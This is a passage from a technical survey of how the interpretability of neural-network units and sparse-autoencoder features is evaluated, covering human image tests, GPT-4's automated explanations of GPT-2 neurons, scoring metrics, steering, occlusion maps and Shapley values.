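and favours the photograph with the larger d. The similarity measure comes from networks tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For individual units, the correlation between the program's scores and people's accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the researchers estimated was possible given the noise in people's answers. The program also predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard, as an experiment with 236 new participants confirmed.

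The program has no description of the unit and cannot form one. Its success shows that matching images by appearance is enough to do well on the task, so a person's high score is weak evidence that they understand the unit. When the researchers applied the program to 835 models, the more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, and GoogLeNet scored highest.

### Answers by elimination

The weakly activating images give participants another way to answer without understanding the unit. If these images show ears of corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can infer that the other photograph is the right choice without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common. A few participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment described this strategy, so the second experiment included conditions without weakly activating images.

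Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do by elimination. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs contain little or no information about what strongly activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1–62.0%) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3–55.9%), so the test was easier to pass by elimination for ResNet-50.

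| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 58% | 57% |

ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, but ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline. (Colin and colleagues give its lead over the baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded figures.)

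Subtracting the baseline is not the only possible correction, however. The last row of the table uses the formula for Cohen's kappa instead:

(0.83 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.58

(0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.57

By this measure, the two models are practically equal. The 2023 study also counted only differences of at least ten points as large enough to matter in practice. The control experiment is therefore good evidence that raw scores can't rank these models, but it does little to show that the transformer is easier to interpret.

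Participants who answer by elimination do use some real knowledge about the unit, such as that corn goes with low activation. For units that respond to the absence of something, this may be an important part of the description. But it doesn't tell participants what raises the activation, which is what top images are supposed to show. The test with hidden patches avoided this problem because it used no weakly activating images, and its condition without references measured the baseline directly.

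Comparisons between models can also depend on whether researchers test single units or directions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a version of the same task with 481 participants and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. It compares units with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, an alternative to sparse autoencoders. The images for these directions were easier to recognise as a group, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 only when the researchers used directions, probably because ResNet-50's single units combine more concepts.

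### Pointing and describing

For their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without a wrong option to rule out. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested SAE features that had a large influence on how the models classified particular photographs. For each feature, participants saw nine top-activating photographs, a heatmap on each one to show where the feature responds, and a synthetic image. They then had to do one of two things:

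- click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond
- write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5

To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph too. Let p be the share of its pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and m the share with a lower value than the map's average. The score is

p / 2m if p is less than m, and 1/2 + (p − m) / 2(1 − m) otherwise

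If 70% of pixels are below the average and the clicked pixel is higher than 91% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.21/0.6 = 0.85. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5.

The researchers had no correct descriptions to compare people's answers with, so they used two indirect measures. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and small crops from the feature's top images, as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Random pairings of descriptions and features have a plausibility of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

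The results come from 377 participants and about 13,400 responses. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained with ImageNet's category labels. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on images alone or on images paired with text.

| Model | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
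| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all four on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The choice of features doesn't seem to explain this. Only about half the SAE features for CLIP and DINOv3 reappeared when the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, but leaving out the unstable features changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

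Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done, with a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. They were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. Finding a set of top images easy to name is therefore not good evidence that the name is right.

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations between their three measures and the models' performance at classifying images or dividing them into regions ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real negative relationship. There was a negative relationship when a program scored 835 models, although it used the older task.

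The plausibility scores also don't measure whether a description predicts the feature's activation, only whether it fits the top images. Someone who described InceptionV1's curve detector as a clock detector might score well, since many of its top images show clocks. Agreement has the same problem if most people make the same mistake. CLIP was both a judge and one of the models tested, but this seems to have mattered little. The researchers repeated the scoring with six other networks, including SigLIP, and SigLIP's own features came last every time.

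### Heatmaps as the answer key

For the pointing task, Colin and colleagues took the correct answer for each photograph from a heatmap made with another interpretability method, RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's activation changes. If hiding parts of the image affects the feature in an unintended way, the heatmap may be wrong, and a participant who understands the feature could lose points for clicking in the right place.

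Participants also saw RISE heatmaps on the nine top images. They could therefore predict the next heatmap by learning what these maps tend to look like, even if the maps don't show what the feature responds to.

To check whether the results depended on RISE, the researchers scored the same clicks using heatmaps from HSIC, a different method that also alters the image and measures the effect. All six scores fell, by 6–14 points. ViT-B was still first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, which is not statistically significant with six models. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are therefore better supported than ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP. Because both methods alter the image, they could share some errors.

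The baseline is uncertain too. Colin and colleagues set the score for a pixel of average value at 0.5 so that chance would mean the same for every feature. But if someone clicks at random, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the formula gives an average score of

3/4 − m/2

This equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the map's average. For a feature that responds to a small area, m might be 0.7, and random clicks would score 0.40. The models with the highest pointing scores tended to have more concentrated heatmaps, so correcting for this would probably increase their lead.

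People don't click at random, however. In the test with hidden patches, they could do better than chance without references by assuming that the main object mattered. The same assumption could help in the pointing task, especially because the researchers selected features that were important for classifying photographs, and many of these probably respond to the main object. Colin and colleagues measured the effect of uninformative references for the old task but report no such control for the new one. Asking people to click without seeing any explanation would show how much of each model's score comes from guessing.

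One of the study's explanations for its results is that models were easier to interpret when their features responded to small areas. This property had a correlation of 0.91 with the pointing score, but the researchers measured both from RISE heatmaps, so part of the correlation may come from the maps. Its correlation with agreement, 0.82, is less open to this objection because the agreement score doesn't use heatmaps, although participants saw them before writing their descriptions.

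A researcher can avoid heatmaps by scoring people's answers against the activations themselves. In a small experiment in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants studied five top images for an SAE feature, with the activation marked on each part of the image. They then saw ten images, five top and five random, and rated the activation in 16 parts of each as low, medium or high.

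This answer key doesn't depend on how the network reacts to masks, but it has a different limitation. Attention mixes information from across the image, so a feature can be active in one place because of something elsewhere. The experiment was also too small to compare models. It started with 21 participants and used two features, one for bare branches and one for water. The researchers excluded participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, which probably made the features seem easier to understand than they were.

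## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons from top-activating text

A large network has too many units for people to describe one at a time, so researchers often have a language model read the top-activating examples instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. A neuron here is an entry in the middle list of an MLP. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

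### Explaining, simulating and scoring

As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues explain in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the researchers first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model. For each neuron, they chose the five excerpts with the highest activation on any one token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and asked for a short explanation. A typical answer was "days of the week".

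To test an explanation, they gave it to a simulator, which was also GPT-4, along with new excerpts but no activations. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the actual activations a:

r = Σ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √(Σ (sₜ − s̄)² × Σ (aₜ − ā)²)

where the sums run over all tokens t in the test excerpts, and s̄ and ā are averages. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

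Most scores were low, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers.

A low score could mean that GPT-4 explained the neuron badly, that the simulator misapplied a good explanation, or that the neuron has no short description. Explanations written by people scored somewhat higher than GPT-4's but were also poor, which suggests that the low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. The prompt's format mattered less. Lee and colleagues showed the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most activating tokens, instead of text with a number after every token. On random neurons, this raised the average score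 from 0.10 to 0.12 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

### Top excerpts and random text

The score depends on the test excerpts. Bills and colleagues used ten per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Activations are usually small in the random excerpts, so an explanation can score well just by separating the two groups.

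*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to SAE features and repeated the test with random excerpts only. The scores were significantly lower, but SAE features still scored higher than the other kinds of direction tested. Single coordinates of the hidden state did no better than random directions, as in the BERT study.

Random text has a drawback too, because a rare feature may not be active in any of the excerpts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore draws its random excerpts only from those in which the feature's activation varies. It skips any feature with fewer than 20 such excerpts among 50,000, so the rarest features get no score.

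One of GPT-2's neurons shows how an explanation can score well and still be too broad. The neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" achieved a high score, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recounts. Suppose that a collection of a million excerpts contains the following numbers of each kind:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
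|---|---|---|
| Contains "stop" | 50 | 950 |
| Doesn't contain "stop" | 0 | 999,000 |

Precision is the share of excerpts fitting the explanation on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of excerpts activating the neuron that fit the explanation. For the explanation "the word 'stop'",

precision = 50 / (50 + 950) = 5%

recall = 50 / (50 + 0) = 100%

The explanation is wrong for 95% of the excerpts it fits, but the test would almost never reveal this. All five top excerpts contain "stop", and the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains "stop" without activating the neuron is

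1 − (1 − 0.00095)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of tests, the explanation could score perfectly. If we treat each excerpt as a single yes-or-no prediction, the correlation over the whole collection is only about √(0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.22. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that the problem is worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific.

### Errors in the best explanations

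Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's explanations for 300 GPT-2 neurons, out of the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active on it. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation.

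The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. A common way to combine the two measures is their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50) ≈ 0.56

Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons. But within this group, explanations with higher simulator scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (correlation −0.1). The scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

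The recall figure may be a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that the best explanations accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. This objection doesn't apply to precision, since a neuron that is inactive on "Thursday" does not detect days of the week in general.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's output as the explanations suggest. If a set of neurons represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving these neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They swapped activations in this way in tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task, they swapped the activations of the neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked most confidently to the relevant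 concept, and compared the effect with that of swapping the activations of the same number of random neurons.

In most tasks, the explained neurons had no more effect than random ones, though neurons for numbers had somewhat more. When the researchers instead chose neurons directly by how well their activations matched the relevant words, swapping them had much larger effects. So there were neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the explanations were a poor way to find them. Even with the directly chosen neurons, it took hundreds to change the output, and the researchers found no task in which one was enough.

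### Wider samples and harder tests

One remedy is to show the explainer examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) did this for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave a larger Llama model 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. Explanations based only on top examples were concise and specific but often failed to fit weaker activations. Taking examples from each tenth of the range could make the explanations too vague. Random sampling from all activating examples covered more varied uses but sometimes covered the strongest ones less well.

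Bills and colleagues found that including lower activations reduced their explanations' scores. But half of their test excerpts were top-activating ones, so the test favoured explanations written to fit those excerpts.

Paulo and colleagues also replaced simulation with simpler tests. In detection, a scoring model is given the explanation and predicts whether each of several excerpts activates the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. Both tests include examples that don't activate the feature. An explanation that identifies the right word but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the two scores helps show what the explanation is missing. EleutherAI, the research group behind these methods, estimated that using them to explain 1.5 million GPT-2 features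 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Researchers often summarise such tests with the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC still depends on the choice of non-activating examples. Random ones almost never contain "stop", so the explanation "the word 'stop'" would have an AUROC close to 1. If all the non-activating examples contained "stop" in other phrases, the explanation would fit every example and the AUROC would fall to about 0.5. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The scoring model then has to separate activating examples from random text and, in a harder version of the test,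 from text that activates a different feature with a similar direction.

Even a good result on a balanced test can go with very low precision in ordinary text. Suppose an explanation fits 90% of activating examples and 5% of the others. If the test has equal numbers of each, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%. But Paulo and colleagues note that a typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. At exactly 0.01%, precision in ordinary text would be

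0.90 × 0.0001 / (0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.2%

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used another kind of test on features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Claude 3 Opus rated how well a feature's description fitted text that activated the feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This can reveal that a feature is also active on unrelated text, but not that its description is too broad, because the ratings never involve text on which the feature is inactive. For example, "the word 'stop'" would get a 3 on every excerpt that activates the "don't stop" neuron.

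Scores also depend on the corpus, as the top sentences for BERT's neuron 221 did. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices such as the corpus and the examples drawn from it. The corpus also determines which features researchers can score. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in a large Gemma autoencoder were never active, compared with 1% when the text was closer to the autoencoder's training data.

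For some features, the effect on the output is easier to describe than the inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. They therefore proposed intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much the resulting text raises the probability a scoring model assigns to the explanation. Unlike detection and fuzzing, this tests a causal claim.

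### The same scores for image features

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts the original explain-and-simulate procedure to SAE features in image networks. The researchers split each image into 16 parts and had one model caption each part. A language model then read the captions and activations for five top-activating images, proposed a concept, and used it to predict the activations for five other top-activating images and five random ones.

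The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and image collection. In one combination, randomly shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the scores depended on what was in the images. Across 14 images, the scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of people who did the same task, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

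A low score is harder to interpret here than for text, because a caption may leave out what the feature responds to. The scores also did not correlate strongly with other common measures of how interpretable SAE features are. Because half the test images are top images, an explanation that is too broad can still score well.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score shows that the network has learned the concept in the explanation. They trained sparse autoencoders on several random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. They also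 used the models as they were before training.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

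The control suggests that the high scores can come from information already in the input. Even in a random network, the word "stop" starts with the same vector every time, and Heap and colleagues suspect that random layers preserve much of this information. If they do, an autoencoder can learn a feature for "stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" will then be correct, but its high score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

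How widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. The researchers measured this spread with entropy, the quantity H in t-SNE's definition of perplexity, where each p is now one token's share of the feature's total activation across its top examples. H is 0 for a feature that is active only on "stop", and 3 for one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. But a high H does not prove that a feature is abstract, since H was also high in the control, where the features had no consistent meaning.

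In an earlier study of a one-layer transformer, published in 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated the trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of their smallest models scored lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The two findings are therefore compatible, though the later one matters more for large models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare or tied to particular inputs. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

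### Switching on a visual feature

Two studies from 2026 describe features without searching a corpus for top examples. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, worked with two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They gave the model a blank white image and added a feature's direction d to the hidden state h of every image patch, in one layer of the vision encoder:

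h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. They then asked the model to describe the image. If the feature represents branches, the model should describe branches although the image is blank. Adding random directions, or the directions of other features, gave much worse descriptions of the feature in question.

To score a description, the researchers used it to generate new images and measured how reliably those images activated the feature more than random photographs did. The top images gave better descriptions than the blank image, but the best descriptions came from combining the two methods, which meant showing the model the top images while strengthening the feature.

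| Source of the description | AUROC, Gemma 3 | AUROC, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature switched on | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images with heatmaps and the feature switched on | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The blank image was most useful for features that respond to backgrounds. For one such feature, the top images produced a description of a bird on a branch, while the blank image produced one of only branches and berries. The grass channel carried the same risk, because its top patches all had other objects in front. The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most. In each model, using top images with heatmaps turned 125 background descriptions into descriptions of animals. Hiding the parts of the images where the feature was inactive reduced this to about 20, but combining heatmaps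 with the switched-on feature barely helped. The error is probably less common among features in general, because these were chosen for their large score differences.

The method shows how the rest of the model uses a feature, which may differ from what activates it. Adding the same direction to every patch can also create hidden states that no photograph would produce. Agreement between the two methods is therefore useful evidence. Descriptions from top images scored higher on most measures when they resembled the descriptions from the blank image.

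### Generating text that activates a feature

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to study. The copy receives a direction v and writes a short text x, which the researchers then run through the original model. The text's score is

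s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ)

where hₜ is the original model's hidden state at token t. Training rewards the copy for texts with high scores. It needs no human labels, and anyone with the original model can check whether a text really activates the direction.

The researchers tested 512 SAE features and generated eight texts for each. At least one text activated the feature for 89% of the features. For 31% of features, the best text produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. A larger corpus would probably contain higher activations and reduce this share. Even with 64 generated texts, 6.5% of features never activated. Failures were common for rare features and for those that depend on position, such as features for lists and tables.

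Generated texts were particularly good at revealing what a direction represents when the researchers had built the direction from examples of a known concept. A judge model given eight generated texts picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time, compared with 61% for the best excerpts from the corpus.

For SAE features, however, the generated texts led to worse explanations. The researchers had a language model write a description from each set of examples, then used detection to test how well the descriptions fitted new excerpts. Descriptions based on generated texts fitted 38% of the excerpts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus excerpts. They were also less likely to fit excerpts that did not activate the feature. This means they were too narrow, which is the opposite of the problem with "stop".

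De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Training rewarded only the strength of the match, and the eight texts generated for a feature were often very similar. The effective number of different texts in each set of eight was about 2.2, compared with 2.9 for corpus excerpts. Choosing generated texts for variety instead of strength did not close the gap.

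## Sliding a grey square over the input of an image classifier

Occlusion hides parts of a single photograph instead of comparing different ones. Zeiler and Fergus used it to test whether their classifier identified the object in a photograph from the object itself or from its surroundings.

### The procedure

Let x be the photograph, f(x) the number to explain, and x₍ₚ₎ the same photograph with a grey square at position p. The effect of hiding that position is

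Δ(p) = f(x) − f(x₍ₚ₎)

To make a map, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Run the network on the original photograph and record f(x).
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with grey, run the network again and record the drop.
3. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Draw each drop as a colour at the centre of its square.

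To explain a classification, f is the probability of a class. To explain a unit, f is its activation. Zeiler and Fergus measured a whole channel by adding up its activations at all positions:

f(x) = Σ aᵢⱼ(x)

where aᵢⱼ is the activation in row i and column j of the channel. They also recorded which label was most probable for each position of the square.

A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction. The map needs 25² = 625 runs of the network, plus one for the original image. Moving the square 4 pixels at a time would need 2,401 runs, and moving it 1 pixel at a time would need 37,249.

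### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three photographs. For each one, they compared the class probability with the activation of the most active channel in the fifth layer.

| Correct label | What the strongest channel responded to | What the classifier depended on most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
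| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |

When the square hid the Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. If the ball in the picture was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The photograph of the Afghan hound contained several objects, and moving the square changed the most probable label to others such as "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

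Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the classifier locates objects and does not just use the general scene. For these three photographs, the maps support the claim that it locates objects. They are weaker evidence that it does not just use the scene, because a small square hides only a little of the background at a time. If the classifier used a lawn as a clue, the rest of the lawn would still be visible.

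A probability also depends on every class in the picture. Suppose that only two classes matter and that their scores are 5 for "Pomeranian" and 3 for "tennis ball". The probability of "Pomeranian" is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88

If hiding the ball lowers its score to 0, the probability of "Pomeranian" rises to 0.99, although the evidence for the dog is the same. Mapping the class score before it is converted to a probability avoids this effect, because only the probability depends on the scores of the competing labels.

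### Strong activations with little effect on the output

In two of the three photographs, the classification changed most when the square hid a different region from the one that most activated the strongest channel. Zeiler and Fergus attribute this to the classifier's use of many channels. A channel's influence depends on its activation and on the weights that later layers give it.

Suppose the score for "car wheel" is a weighted sum of two channels, ignoring the layers in between. The text channel has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 1. The wheel channel has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 8. Hiding the text removes the strongest activation but lowers the score only from 9 to 8.

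Text might also raise the scores of several vehicle classes equally. It would then help to distinguish cars from dogs, but would not affect the choice between "car wheel" and "racer", one of the competing labels in this photograph.

An occlusion map of a channel therefore can't replace an occlusion map of the output. Even when the two maps match, as they did for the Pomeranian, testing whether the channel affects the label requires ablating the channel.

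### Matching parts of dogs' faces

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network treats the same part of different dogs in a similar way. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For photograph i, they calculated how the activation vector of a layer changed:

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector for the original and x̃ᵢ the vector for the photograph with the part hidden. They then compared only the signs of these changes between pairs of photographs. A low score means that hiding the part tended to push the same units in the same direction in different dogs.

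| Hidden part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part of the dog | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the scores for the eyes and nose were clearly lower than those for random parts, which suggests that the network represents these parts consistently. The difference almost disappeared in layer 7. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds.

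Five photographs give only ten pairs. Position could also explain some of the result, because units in layer 5 still correspond to places in the image. If the left eye was in roughly the same place in all five photographs, hiding it would affect many of the same units even if the network had no representation of eyes. Hiding the same arbitrary position in all five photographs would test this. The five-photograph experiment is in the 2013 version of the paper but not in the version published in 2014.

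### Measuring receptive fields

Occlusion can also show how much of its receptive field a unit uses. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* examines two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on scenes. For each unit, the researchers chose the images that activated it most from a pool of 200,000. They then covered part of each image with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels, at positions 3 pixels apart, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each image.

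The change in activation for each copy gave a map of the pixels that affected the unit. The researchers centred each map on the unit's position, then averaged the maps. The table compares the width of the resulting areas, in pixels, with the width that the network's design allows.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, ImageNet network | Measured, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
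| 2, after pooling | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

In the fifth layer of the ImageNet network, the measured area is (70.3/195)² ≈ 13% of the theoretical one, so cropping top-activating images to the measured area would remove much of the irrelevant background that made R-CNN's units hard to interpret. But the sizes varied a lot between units, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in this layer.

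The difference arises partly because pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more routes to the unit. For a single row of pixels and filters three pixels wide, the five pixels in the receptive field after two layers have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. After three layers, the numbers are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes, so the edges have little effect. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence approaches a Gaussian distribution and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

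The measured sizes may still be too small for some units. If a unit responds to a large area of grass, an 11-pixel patch hides so little of it that the activation may hardly change, wherever the patch is placed.

### When either region is enough

Occlusion can miss regions that can substitute for each other, as in the grass example, because it measures the effect of hiding one region while the rest of the image stays visible.

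Suppose a photograph shows two Pomeranians, and either is enough for the classifier to give the right label with a score of 1. Hiding one dog doesn't change the score because the other is still visible, so the map is blank, even though the score would be 0 without the dogs. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the same error with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value leaves the answer at 1, so a method that masks one value at a time gives both values zero importance.

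Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle only if both wheels are visible. Hiding either wheel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each wheel seems responsible for the whole score. The two effects add up to 2, twice the original score.

Shapley values are a common way to correct these totals. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let F(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. To find the Shapley value of region i, start with everything hidden and reveal the n regions one by one in a random order. The value is the average increase in the score when region i appears:

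φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of regions in S. Occlusion calculates only one of these increases, for the set that contains all the other regions.

Two regions can appear in only two orders. If either dog is enough, A raises the score by 1 when it appears first and by 0 when second, an average of 1/2. If the classifier needs both wheels, A raises the score by 0 when it appears first and by 1 when second, so the average is again 1/2.

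| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Score with B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of hiding A | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |

Shapley values correct the blank map and the double counting, but each region gets 1/2 in both cases, so the values don't distinguish between them. The same is true of any method that obeys two of the rules that define Shapley values: the values must add up to the total change in the score, and interchangeable regions must receive equal shares.

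The last row of the table does separate the cases. It uses a formula on which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, base a method for measuring combined effects:

F(A and B) − F(A) − F(B) + F(neither)

The result is negative if the regions duplicate each other, positive if they work only together, and zero if their effects simply add up.

All these numbers depend on what the network receives in place of a hidden region. Štrumbelj and Kononenko average over the possible values of the hidden inputs. With both inputs of "1 OR 1" hidden, the average output is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to explain. Each input still gets half of this, or 1/8. For "1 AND 1", the average output is 1/4, so each input gets half of the remaining 3/4, or 3/8.

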